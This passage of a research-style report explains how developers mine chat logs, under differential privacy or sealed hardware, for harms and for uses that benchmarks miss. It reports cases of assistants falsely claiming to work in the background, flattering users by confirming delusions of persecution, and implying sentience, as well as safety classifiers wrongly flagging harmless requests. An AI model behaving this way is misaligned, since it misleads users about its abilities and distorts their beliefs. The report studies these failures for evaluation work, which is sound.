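4. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, labels each transcript, for example as a reminder or a business meeting. The software resets the model after each upload so that no information carries over.
5. The software adds up the labels, adds noise and releases only the totals.

Anyone can build the programs from their public source code and check that they match the entries in the log. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) give ε = 1 for the Recorder topics they published and say this protects a whole user, while Cheu and colleagues say the system protects one upload. The two statements agree only if each user makes a single upload in the period the guarantee covers; for a user who made seven, ε would be 7.

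Privacy here requires both the hardware, which restricts who can see the transcripts, and the noise, which limits what the totals reveal. Without the noise, Google might see a count of 12 transcripts about eviction on Monday and 13 on Tuesday. If only one phone had uploaded in between, Google would know that its recording was about eviction. Without the hardware, the totals would still be safe to publish, but an employee with access to the server could read the transcripts.

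Noise also protects against fake uploads. An operator could mix one real transcript with 99 invented ones and subtract the invented ones from the total. A minimum group size of 50 wouldn't prevent this, but noise would still hide the real transcript.

The hardware's protection is less certain than the mathematical guarantee provided by the noise. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon acknowledges known attacks on current hardware. Cheu and colleagues add that the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory use could leak information. They also have to assume that the chip's manufacturer is not working with Google against users.

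The model in the sealed hardware can do more than label topics, which is the most promising feature for evaluators. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest having it judge whether Recorder's summaries are accurate, which would give developers a failure rate for real recordings that nobody has read. But the current model is small, and Tandon gives a limit of about 100,000 inputs per batch. Private clustering inside the hardware is still future work.

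The system can count categories that an analyst lists in advance or release new ones that the model generates. It releases a new category only if enough uploads share it. In Tandon's illustration, the system releases common labels such as "reminder" but withholds "alien encounter". An evaluator searching for unfamiliar uses would often most want the rare categories that this rule withholds.

### Asking more than one question

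With Clio, an analyst who gets a confusing answer can easily reword the question and run it again. Under differential privacy, each new question about the same conversations uses more of the privacy budget. If a developer divides a total epsilon of 1 equally among 20 questions, each gets 0.05, and the noise in each count grows to about ±60. That much noise hardly affects the count of 4,000 landlord letters but makes a count of ten meaningless.

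Sealed hardware can enforce the budget. In an example policy from Cheu and colleagues, the system may use each upload only once, so an analyst who words a question badly has to wait for new uploads to try again. It makes sense to test the wording on public conversations first.

A developer can publish counts every month with a new privacy budget each time, as long as each month's counts use only new conversations. Someone who uses the assistant every month still loses a little more privacy with each publication.

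### Choosing a method

| | Informal layers, as in Clio | Differential privacy, as in Urania | Sealed hardware with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the raw data | A few authorised staff | Whoever the company allows | Nobody, if the hardware works |
| What protects people in the results | Instructions to models, minimum cluster sizes and reviews | Noise with a proven limit | Noise with a proven limit |
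| An attacker who adds conversations | May expose someone | Cannot exceed the limit | Cannot exceed the limit |
| A group of ten conversations | Hidden if the minimum is 50 | Usually lost | Usually lost, unless the analyst named the category in advance |
| Asking another question | Costs computing time | Uses the privacy budget | Uses the privacy budget, and the policy may forbid it |
| Reading examples to check a result | Possible for authorised staff | Possible only outside the guarantee | Impossible |

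Informal privacy layers with strict access controls are the most practical choice when searching internally for unknown failures, because staff can lower the minimum cluster size and read the conversations behind a strange result. Differential privacy is better suited to publishing how common known categories are, especially when the log is large. Sealed hardware makes most sense for data that a company shouldn't hold at all, such as recordings from people's phones.

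A developer could also combine them by finding categories internally and then publishing noisy counts of them. But adding noise to a count doesn't protect the category's name. If an analyst took the name "eviction of a village teacher" from a private conversation, publishing it could expose the teacher, however small the count's epsilon. The developer would have to replace it with a general name that doesn't depend on any one conversation, such as "eviction".

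## Searching the logs for harms and model misbehaviour

Grouping conversations by topic can scatter a failure, such as a wrong legal deadline, over so many clusters that it is rare in each. Suppose a log contains 1,000 conversations with this error, spread evenly over 50 clusters of 4,000 conversations. They make up 0.5% of each cluster. An analyst who reads 50 random conversations from one cluster has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and would probably dismiss it as a stray mistake.

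Topic clusters can also hide a harm that is concentrated in a few subjects. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate was highest in relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% of conversations showed moderate or severe signs of this, so a summary of that topic would mostly describe conversations without them.

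An evaluator therefore has to search for failures directly. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have done this by comparing two detectors of harmful conversations, by looking for users whose mood gets worse, and by defining a harm in advance and counting how often it occurs.

### Where two detectors disagree

Anthropic uses safety classifiers to flag conversations that may break its rules. To find out where these classifiers go wrong, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a random sample of conversations and give each a concern score from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

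The correlation across clusters was *r* = 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two measures rose together in a perfect straight line. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so each measure accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. The measures broadly agree, but they could still disagree on many clusters.

Some harmless clusters had many flags. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because these, like the attempts to track someone that Anthropic prohibits, contain a lot of personal details. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, programming questions related to security, and requests for help choosing a profile picture.

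Other clusters had high concern scores, but the classifiers flagged too few of their conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content, although Anthropic's rules cover them. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.

Both kinds of error can be used to design tests. A suite of prompts for writing explicit material could also include prompts for translating it, and a suite for unnecessary blocking could include game statistics and résumés. Claude may have refused a request that the classifier failed to flag, so the test has to examine the reply as well as the classifier's decision.

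Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer. That is reasonable for Dungeons & Dragons, where the classifier was clearly wrong, but less so for dark fiction, where people disagree about what is harmful. A cluster's flag rate can also be correct even when the classifiers make many errors, for example if they flag 100 harmless conversations and miss 100 harmful ones. Comparing the two detectors on individual conversations would reveal these errors.

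The larger limitation is that neither detector checks for ordinary mistakes. A response that gives the wrong legal deadline gets a low concern score and no flag, so the detectors agree and the cluster appears to have no problems. Comparing the detectors is still a good way to find where they miss harms that a developer already prohibits.

### Where users become unhappy

A wrong deadline doesn't break any of the rules for users, but a tenant who discovers the error will probably be annoyed. Sheahan used reactions like this to search ChatGPT conversations. A reasoning model picks out conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then checks whether the assistant did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and quotes the evidence. Models then cluster these diagnoses, instead of the conversation topics, and summarise each cluster.

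Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. This makes mood a useful clue, but a search that relies on it could still miss most violations. Here is an example with invented rates for a million conversations:

| | Mood gets worse | Mood does not get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 900,000 |
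| Share with a violation | 2% | 1% |
| Violations | 2,000 | 9,000 |

Searching only the first group cuts the number of conversations the judge has to examine per violation found from about 91 to 50, but it misses 9,000 of the 11,000 violations (82%).

Some of the faults would be hard to find any other way. In the conversation where the assistant falsely promised to work in the background, it gave delivery times, then contradicted itself about its progress and finally admitted it couldn't do the work. The judge inferred the assistant's real abilities from these contradictions. In another conversation, the assistant ended eight replies in a row by offering to do something instead of doing it, until the user told it to stop. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a test that scored replies one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

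The search found one case partly by luck. The user who wanted a message asking for a gift card had written about their own distress in it, and the judge counted this as a sign that the user's mood was getting worse. The search might have missed the same scam if the message had been cheerful.

Sheahan also tested how well different models performed as judges. The test set combined real conversations with ones in which people had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it contained a higher proportion of problems than normal traffic. Each judge rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 7. Sheahan compared the ratings with those of human experts and measured detection with the F1 score:

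**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain a problem, with recall, the share of real problems that the judge flags. GPT-5 did best on both severity and F1, followed by o3 and then o1, two older OpenAI reasoning models. The higher F1 scores came from better recall, and letting a model reason for longer helped a little. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this work.

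Problems were unusually common in the test set, so a judge that scored well there could still produce mostly false alarms in real traffic. For example, suppose a judge catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If half the conversations contain a problem, about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, about 15% of its flags are correct. Clustering the diagnoses helps if the false alarms are scattered, but not if the judge keeps making the same mistake.

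Sheahan also checked the method by comparing the faults that judges found in different models. The judges reported that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, as users, and OpenAI in its release notes, had already suggested. This is good evidence that the method detects real differences, but it isn't good evidence that the method finds unknown ones.

Many unhappy users may also leave little sign of it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and tested whether methods could identify those replies from what the user wrote next. The best methods had an average precision, measured across stricter and looser cut-offs, of about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and random guessing would score 17.8%.

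Showing GPT-5.1 the assistant's reply as well as the user's next message lowered its score to about 20%. It seems to have misclassified some ordinary changes of subject as dissatisfaction. Some messages are clear only when read with the user's previous message. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, then replied to the assistant's draft with "SHORTER".

The dataset is small, and Sheahan's judges looked for a change over a conversation, which may be easier to detect than dissatisfaction in one message. Still, given Saito and colleagues' results, a search based on reactions is unlikely to find most of the replies users dislike.

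Users also complain about some kinds of failure more than others. In *WildFeedback* (2024), the most common reasons expert annotators gave for judging a user dissatisfied were factual errors and replies that needed revision. Users can recognise these faults, but a tenant who doesn't know the law has no reason to complain about being given the wrong legal deadline.

### Starting from a theory of harm

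Sharma and colleagues began with a harm that users may not recognise, which they call *situational disempowerment*. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these outcomes.

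The researchers also recorded four "amplifying factors" that might make the harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. None of these counts as disempowerment by itself. Deferring to a doctor's authority, for example, is usually sensible.

The study covered about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025:

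1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors.
3. Opus described what the assistant and user had done in the conversations.
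4. Clio's methods grouped the descriptions and produced summaries for the researchers to read.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
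| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In one severe cluster, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to tell users that technical glitches and coincidences proved that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with users' existing beliefs, and seldom from Claude inventing facts. It tended to get worse during a conversation, whereas the other two kinds were usually stable.

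To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and was within one level on 96%. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the Haiku filter wrongly removed about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale, so the study's rates may be slightly too low.

False positives could make the rates too high. A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion, or roughly 1% of the conversations that passed the filter. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of harmless conversations as severe, those errors could account for almost the whole total. Fifty conversations, chosen to include many severe cases, are too few to rule this out. Agreement within one level doesn't rule out inflated rates either, because moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus rated one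 moderate case in ten as severe, those errors would make up about half of the reported severe cases.

The clusters revealed one such error. The authority scale was meant to detect users who submitted to the assistant, but it also picked up users who made the assistant call *them* "Master". Some of the severe cases were just lines like "Problem solved, my master" in computer code. This may partly explain why the scale had more severe cases than moderate ones.

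Sharma and colleagues say their results shouldn't be read as precise estimates. But the rates show roughly how large a sample an evaluator would need to study these conversations, and the clusters are good evidence that the behaviour occurs. Even if three quarters of the severe reality cases were false positives, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 19,000 real ones among them.

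### When users approve of the harm

Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and the pattern was consistent across topics.

Approval fell when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, still gave above-average ratings. Some ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and most expressed no regret.

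Part of this result may come from how the study defines the harm. The instructions for rating reality distortion count user disagreement as a reason for a lower score, and describe severe cases as ones where the user rarely pushes back. This partly selects for users who were happy with the conversation. Likewise, the study often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, so low ratings for those conversations are expected. People who click the rating buttons may not be typical, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more cautious reply.

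The reason the users were satisfied hardly matters to an evaluator choosing how to search. If a tenant comes to believe that their landlord is spying on them and thanks the assistant for confirming it, a search for displeasure will probably miss the conversation. The search might catch a tenant who becomes more frightened with each reply, because fear also counts as a worsening mood, but it would find no such sign in a user who is delighted to be told that they are a prophet.

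A search based on disempowerment has different gaps. The user who lost data to an Excel macro kept their own beliefs and values, and the Haiku filter would probably have removed the conversation as purely technical. The table below shows roughly which search would find each of four imaginary conversations.

| What happens | Comparing safety detectors | Looking for worsening mood | Rating disempowerment |
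|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags a harmless letter because it contains a name and address | Likely, if there are many such letters | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The assistant gives the wrong deadline, and the tenant returns angry | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| The assistant agrees that the landlord is a spy, and the tenant is grateful | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| The assistant gives the wrong deadline, and the tenant never finds out | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if the rating model spots the error |

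An evaluator looking for factual mistakes that nobody complains about needs a judge that checks the answer itself, ideally against a reliable source. This takes more work than searching for bad reactions because the judge has to examine ordinary conversations too.

User approval can also mislead a developer during training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies so that training can favour the better ones. For each of 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated up to 32 replies and selected the one with the highest score. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so developers can't assume that a general preference for helpful, honest and harmless replies will remove the behaviour.

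### Discovering a harm or measuring one

A search of the logs *discovers* a category if nobody had written it down beforehand; otherwise it *measures* a known one. Counting known harms, however accurately, won't reveal what a test suite has left out.

Clio's comparison of detectors was mostly about known harms. Anthropic had already banned explicit content and trained classifiers to find it. Tamkin and colleagues discovered where those classifiers failed, including on conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, a failure that seems very hard to predict.

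Sheahan's search was more open, since the judges had no list of failures to look for. Even so, most of the published examples broke a rule already in the Model Spec, such as being honest or asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Discovering the specific behaviours was still valuable, because a tester who knows only that an assistant should be honest may not think to check whether it promises to work in the background. Sheahan hopes the method will also expose harms the Model Spec doesn't cover. The closest example was the message asking for a gift card. Sheahan thinks writing it probably didn't violate the Model Spec, although the user's request broke OpenAI's separate rules for users.

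The disempowerment study is mainly a measurement. Its general subject came from theory, but its categories came partly from logged conversations. Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise the parts of user-rated conversations that related to human empowerment, then clustered the summaries. They used the clusters and their own reasoning to choose the three distortions and the amplifying factors. To set the boundaries between severity levels, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 invent examples and ask a researcher how severe each one was.

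The researchers then counted the harms in a separate sample, the random one from December. This is good practice because people tend to notice a category in a sample where it happens to be unusually common. If an analyst tries 1,000 categories on one sample and picks the most frequent of the surprising ones, some will have ranked high by chance and will be rarer in the next sample.

Evaluators can also find new categories by examining conversations already scored on existing ones. Clustering the conversations that scored high for attachment revealed users who wrote memory documents and recognition rituals to preserve an AI companion's identity between conversations. An evaluator could now define a category for this behaviour and ask how an assistant should respond when a user is grieving for an earlier session.

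It makes sense to begin with an open search, define any promising category, and then measure it in fresh conversations. Before the search, evaluators could list the failures they expect to find. Comparing the results with that list would show how much was new and help keep them from describing every finding as a discovery.

### What a conversation cannot show

A conversation doesn't reliably reveal what the user intends. Someone who asks how to find a landlord's home address may want to deliver legal papers or threaten the landlord, and can give the same innocent explanation in either case. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found long roleplays about abuse and self-harm in which it was unclear whether the subject had personal significance for the user. A test based on such conversations should check how the assistant handles the uncertainty, because the log doesn't show which interpretation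 of the user is correct.

Logs also usually don't show what happens after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people may regret a message without returning to tell Claude. The argument is plausible, but the researchers had checked the method on only a handful of real cases, so false positives could also make the figures too high. They found no confirmed cases of a user adopting values that weren't their own, but recognising one would require knowing the user's earlier values.

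The study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect dependence that develops over months of short, harmless-looking requests. It also couldn't explain why disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual. More vulnerable people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As the models improved, fewer people may also have complained about basic errors, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of rated conversations.

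Another way to find serious harm is to start with people who say they have experienced it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these users belonged to a support group. The study used 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviour. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

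These percentages don't measure how common such harm is among all users, since the researchers chose cases in which harm had occurred. But the logs average more than 20,000 messages per person, enough to show how a delusion develops. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general chat datasets don't capture these long histories or the emotional dynamics of vulnerable users. An evaluator working from WildChat, where the average conversation has 2.5 turns, would have little chance of seeing either.

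## Comparing what people do with what benchmarks test

The landlord letters and the false promises of background work are only candidates for new tests, because someone may already have published a suitable one. Checking takes care because a benchmark can cover the same subject as a cluster without testing what the users in that cluster want.

### Checking whether a test exists

An evaluator first lists the existing tests, including the developer's internal ones. A model can then summarise each test item by answering the same facet question it answered for the conversations, such as "What task is the user requesting?", so that test items and conversations can be compared. Software embeds the summaries and finds the test items whose summaries are most similar to each conversation's. Someone then reads a sample of the pairs and decides which are real matches.

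*MixEval* (2024) matched questions found on the web with similar benchmark items to build a test that resembled real use. *LIME* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle images, used matching to look for gaps in benchmark coverage. For each of 45,200 real user questions, software retrieved the ten most similar benchmark items. A model then checked their relevance, because the search always returns ten items, however poor the match. The 1,100 relevant items fell into a few categories, such as data analysis and object recognition, and included nothing on face recognition or scene description.

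The person reading the pairs has to compare more than the topic. Here is how a multiple-choice question on tenancy law differs from a landlord letter:

| | Landlord letter | Exam question |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Tenancy | Tenancy |
| Task | Check a draft | Choose the correct statement of the law |
| Format | A corrected letter with comments | One of four options |
| Length | A pasted letter and several turns | One short question |
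| Success criterion | The tenant can safely send the letter | The answer matches the answer key |

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, found this kind of mismatch. They compared the opening questions of about 6,000 conversations on climate change, half of them from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with ClimaQA, a benchmark that models had written from textbooks. Up to 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or a piece of writing. Because the benchmark was mostly about atmospheric science, they repeated the comparison on that topic alone, and the differences remained. ClimaQA tests graduate-level knowledge and may never have been meant to represent the public's questions. But an evaluator who matched questions to benchmarks by topic would wrongly count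 people's questions about the atmosphere as covered.

A benchmark that seems to match a real use often differs from it in how success is judged. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 81.3% of the benchmarks it reviewed used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, but exact matching can't judge how good a letter is. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. The researchers chose these deployments to study this problem, so the sample doesn't show how common it is.

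Conversation length matters more for some clusters than for others. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) checked 171 security and privacy prompts from WildChat and found that only 10 depended on the rest of the conversation. Single-turn tests would miss little with prompts like these, but they couldn't show whether an assistant corrects a wrong deadline when a tenant questions it.

A test on a different topic may still cover the behaviour, so it makes sense to search for tests by behaviour as well as by task. For example, *KWBench* (2026) measures whether models notice problems in professional work that nobody has pointed out to them. Noticing that a tenant hasn't named a country is a similar skill, but a model that does well on KWBench may not ask tenants where they live, so this would need checking.

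### Measuring coverage

Once each cluster has been compared with the tests, an evaluator can calculate how much of the product's use they cover:

**usage-weighted coverage = sum over clusters of (cluster's share of use × its degree of coverage)**

The degree of coverage runs from 0 to 1. One way to measure it is the share of a cluster's conversations that have at least one test item above a chosen similarity. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In this invented example, the log and the tests stay the same and only the threshold changes:

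| Cluster | Share of use | Covered at 0.6 | Covered at 0.7 | Covered at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 25% | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| Factual questions | 20% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Other writing and editing | 30% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Landlord letters | 0.4% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Everything else | 24.6% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| **Usage-weighted coverage** | | **80%** | **55%** | **29%** |

At a threshold of 0.6, the landlord letters look almost fully covered because exam questions on tenancy law count as matches, but at 0.8 nothing matches them. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold, and the choice of threshold can also affect which of two test suites looks better. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) found this in a different matching task, where raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.70 generally lowered the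 scores and the ranking of methods varied.

A sensible way to set the threshold is to have people judge a few hundred pairs and see how similar two texts usually have to be before they match. An evaluator could also use two thresholds. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember their work with users, accepts pairs at 0.82 or above, rejects those below 0.67, and leaves the rest to a model that judges whether each text implies the other. In a coverage study, people could decide the middle cases and check some of the highest-scoring pairs, since two texts on the same topic can be very similar even when the tasks differ.

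Rare uses have little effect on the total. Covering the landlord letters completely would raise it by at most 0.4 percentage points, so an evaluator looking for gaps should read the individual rows.

Unweighted coverage can be even more misleading. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) used a model to match tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. It defined coverage as the share of the database's categories that at least one task matched, and reported 56.5% for fields of work. But only 0.3% of the benchmark examples involved legal work, although 70% of that work is digital. Every percentage the paper reports for fields of work is a multiple of 1/23, and the database has 23 job families, so a single matching task seems to be enough to count a whole family as covered.

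Wang and colleagues also compared the tasks with employment and found that most were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US jobs. Employment figures complement usage logs because they include work that people don't yet bring to an assistant.

Heavily tested fields have gaps too. *TerminalWorld* (2026) built 1,530 tasks from real command-line work and compared them with the 241 tasks in Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark. Common jobs such as managing cloud infrastructure were severely underrepresented in Terminal-Bench. An evaluator who grouped all programming tasks into one cluster would miss these gaps.

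### Six capabilities and four benchmarks

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared use with benchmarks by hand. They started with job tasks that ChatGPT could greatly speed up, as identified in a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. They grouped these tasks into six capabilities, then checked the groups against Anthropic's data, which match more than four million Claude prompts to occupational tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks made up just over half of all use, so Miller and Tang reviewed only those and assigned each to one or more capabilities.

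They then collected about 20 benchmarks from the release documents of seven AI companies. They judged each on whether its prompts resembled real requests, whether it had a clear standard of accuracy, whether it rewarded clear answers, how broad its content was, and whether it measured the time or effort saved. After a wider search, they found suitable benchmarks for four of the six capabilities:

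| Capability | Share of use among the top 100 tasks | Preferred benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena, where people vote on web applications built by models |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generation | 25.5% | The creative writing section of Chatbot Arena |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions |
| Summarization | 16.6% | MRCR, which tests finding planted information in long texts |
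| Data structuring | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several capabilities. Checking a landlord letter counts as reviewing work, so by this account no widely used benchmark covers it.

Even the count of four may be too high. MRCR tests whether a model can find planted information, which is a different task from writing a summary, so it would probably fail the comparison in the first table. When Miller and Tang compare models on summarization, they use FACTS Grounding instead, which checks whether answers are faithful to a source document.

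The 58.9% for reviewing work is also hard to interpret because it includes correcting errors in existing software, which coding benchmarks already test to some extent. OpenAI's figures are better evidence that people want their prose reviewed. *How2Everything* (2026) cites them to justify a new benchmark for how-to instructions. Editing or critiquing text that the user provides accounts for 10.6% of ChatGPT conversations, compared with 8.5% for how-to advice.

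The classification rests on the judgement of two people, and another pair might have drawn the categories differently. The authors worked from task descriptions and wrote the example prompts themselves, so they couldn't see what users had asked. The authors also report that the Danish sample contained 21 tasks, but later say they grouped 32. The broad conclusion that benchmarks neglect reviewing doesn't depend on the exact count, but the discrepancy makes the first stage hard to reproduce.

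Later benchmarks fill part of both gaps. Code review is now fairly well served:

- Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, test models on 1,000 real proposals to change software.
- *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares models' comments on 350 such proposals with the comments of human reviewers.
- *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) has 2,269 tasks in which the review takes several rounds, and finds that models do worse as the number of rounds increases.

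Fewer benchmarks cover prose. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) evaluates feedback on fiction. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) plants errors in academic manuscripts and tests 20 models on tasks such as checking the manuscripts against a journal's rules. Neither benchmark tests whether a letter written for a tenant fits the law of a country that the tenant may not have mentioned.

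Coverage of data structuring has improved more. *StructEval* (2025) covers 18 formats and includes converting between them, while *OmniStruct* (2025) covers a range of tasks but only one format, JSON. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models on extracting data from ordinary text into JSON. The right prompting strategy helped weaker models produce valid files but increased errors in meaning, so a test that checked only the format would have given worse answers higher scores. The journal benchmark includes formatting references, which is close to Miller and Tang's example of converting a reference list from Chicago to APA style.

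These benchmarks don't necessarily contradict Miller and Tang, who were looking for widely adopted ones. StructEval, for example, appeared before the August 2025 version of their paper. If a suitable benchmark exists but a developer doesn't run it, the easiest solution is to add it to the developer's suite.

### Looking for gaps with a model's own concepts

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature, or concept, gets an automatic label, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

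The method runs each test item through the model and averages a concept's activation over the item's tokens, so that long items don't count for more. It then calculates how well benchmark *b* covers concept *c*:

**coverage(*b*, *c*) = total activation of *c* in *b* / average total activation of all concepts in *b***

A value of 1 means average coverage. Suppose a concept for formal complaints has a total activation of 2 in one benchmark, where the average concept has 8. Its coverage there is 0.25. If the concept is inactive in the other nine benchmarks of a suite, its coverage for the whole suite is the mean of the ten values, 0.025. The researchers call a concept missing if this mean is close to zero.

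A second formula gives the model's performance on each concept:

**model score(*b*, *c*) = sum over items of (item's score × activation of *c*) / sum over items of activation of *c***

If the model gets an item with activation 0.9 right and one with activation 0.1 wrong, it scores 90% on that concept. A low score doesn't prove that the model is weak on the concept, because the concept may happen to appear in the hardest items.

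The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Of more than 45,000 concepts, 314 were missing from all ten benchmarks, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". The benchmarks covered very little about keeping professional boundaries in roleplay. English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts. In a separate analysis of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, computer security was among the most underrepresented concepts.

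The missing concept about needing more information applies to the landlord letters, where the assistant should have asked which country the tenant lived in. But the result partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, since none of the ten was designed to test refusals or clarifying questions. The formula also uses the text of the test item, so a concept that becomes active mainly when the assistant writes its reply could look missing even if the benchmark tests it.

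A more basic objection is that the concepts come from a model under study. If the model has no internal concept of Scottish tenancy law, the method can't reveal that the benchmarks omit it, and the model may fail on exactly that topic. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They chose internal concepts over ordinary text embeddings because the gaps then concern something the model represents and the concepts are easier to interpret.

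They also repeated the analysis with concepts from another model, Gemma 2 2B, and found similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. This makes it less likely that the main themes are specific to one model, but it doesn't rule out a shared blind spot, which is quite possible for small models trained on similar text. In another check, they dropped a random 20% of the test items 100 times, and the scores barely changed. That check doesn't answer the objection, because it used the same concepts each time.

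The method also doesn't show which gaps matter to users, because it compares benchmarks with a list of concepts, not a log. A developer could run logged conversations through the same autoencoder and look for concepts that are common in the log but rare in the tests. The developer would still need to cluster conversations to find uses that the model doesn't represent well.

### Ranking the gaps

A developer will usually find more gaps than it can afford to fill. One way to rank them is:

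**priority = share of use × failure rate in a pilot × severity**

The pilot is a small trial in which experts check the model's answers to requests from the cluster. Severity measures how much harm a typical failure does compared with a minor one. Here are two imaginary clusters without adequate tests:

| | Coding | Landlord letters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 25% | 0.4% |
| Failure rate | 1% | 2% |
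| Severity | 1 | 50 |
| Priority | 0.25% | 0.4% |

Coding is more than 60 times as common as the landlord letters and produces about 31 times as many failures. The landlord letters rank higher only because a wrong deadline could lead to a tenant losing their home, while a coding error might waste ten minutes of someone's time. If existing tests already covered 90% of the coding failures, the priority of the rest would fall to 0.025%.

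Real categories can be just as rare. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* found 14,727 relevant prompts in 3.2 million WildChat conversations, or about one per 217 conversations. Ranking by frequency would put them far below requests for essay help, although bad advice about a hacked bank account could do much more damage.

Duplicate clusters also distort the ranking. If the landlord letters were split equally among three clusters, each cluster would have a priority of about 0.13% and rank below coding, so analysts should merge duplicates before ranking.

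In this example, the letters come first only if the severity figure is above about 31. If the developer's engineers choose 10, the letters' priority is 0.08%, and if housing advisers choose 100, it is 0.8%. Neither group is obviously right, because the engineers may not know what happens to a tenant who misses a deadline, and the advisers mostly meet people whose cases have gone badly.

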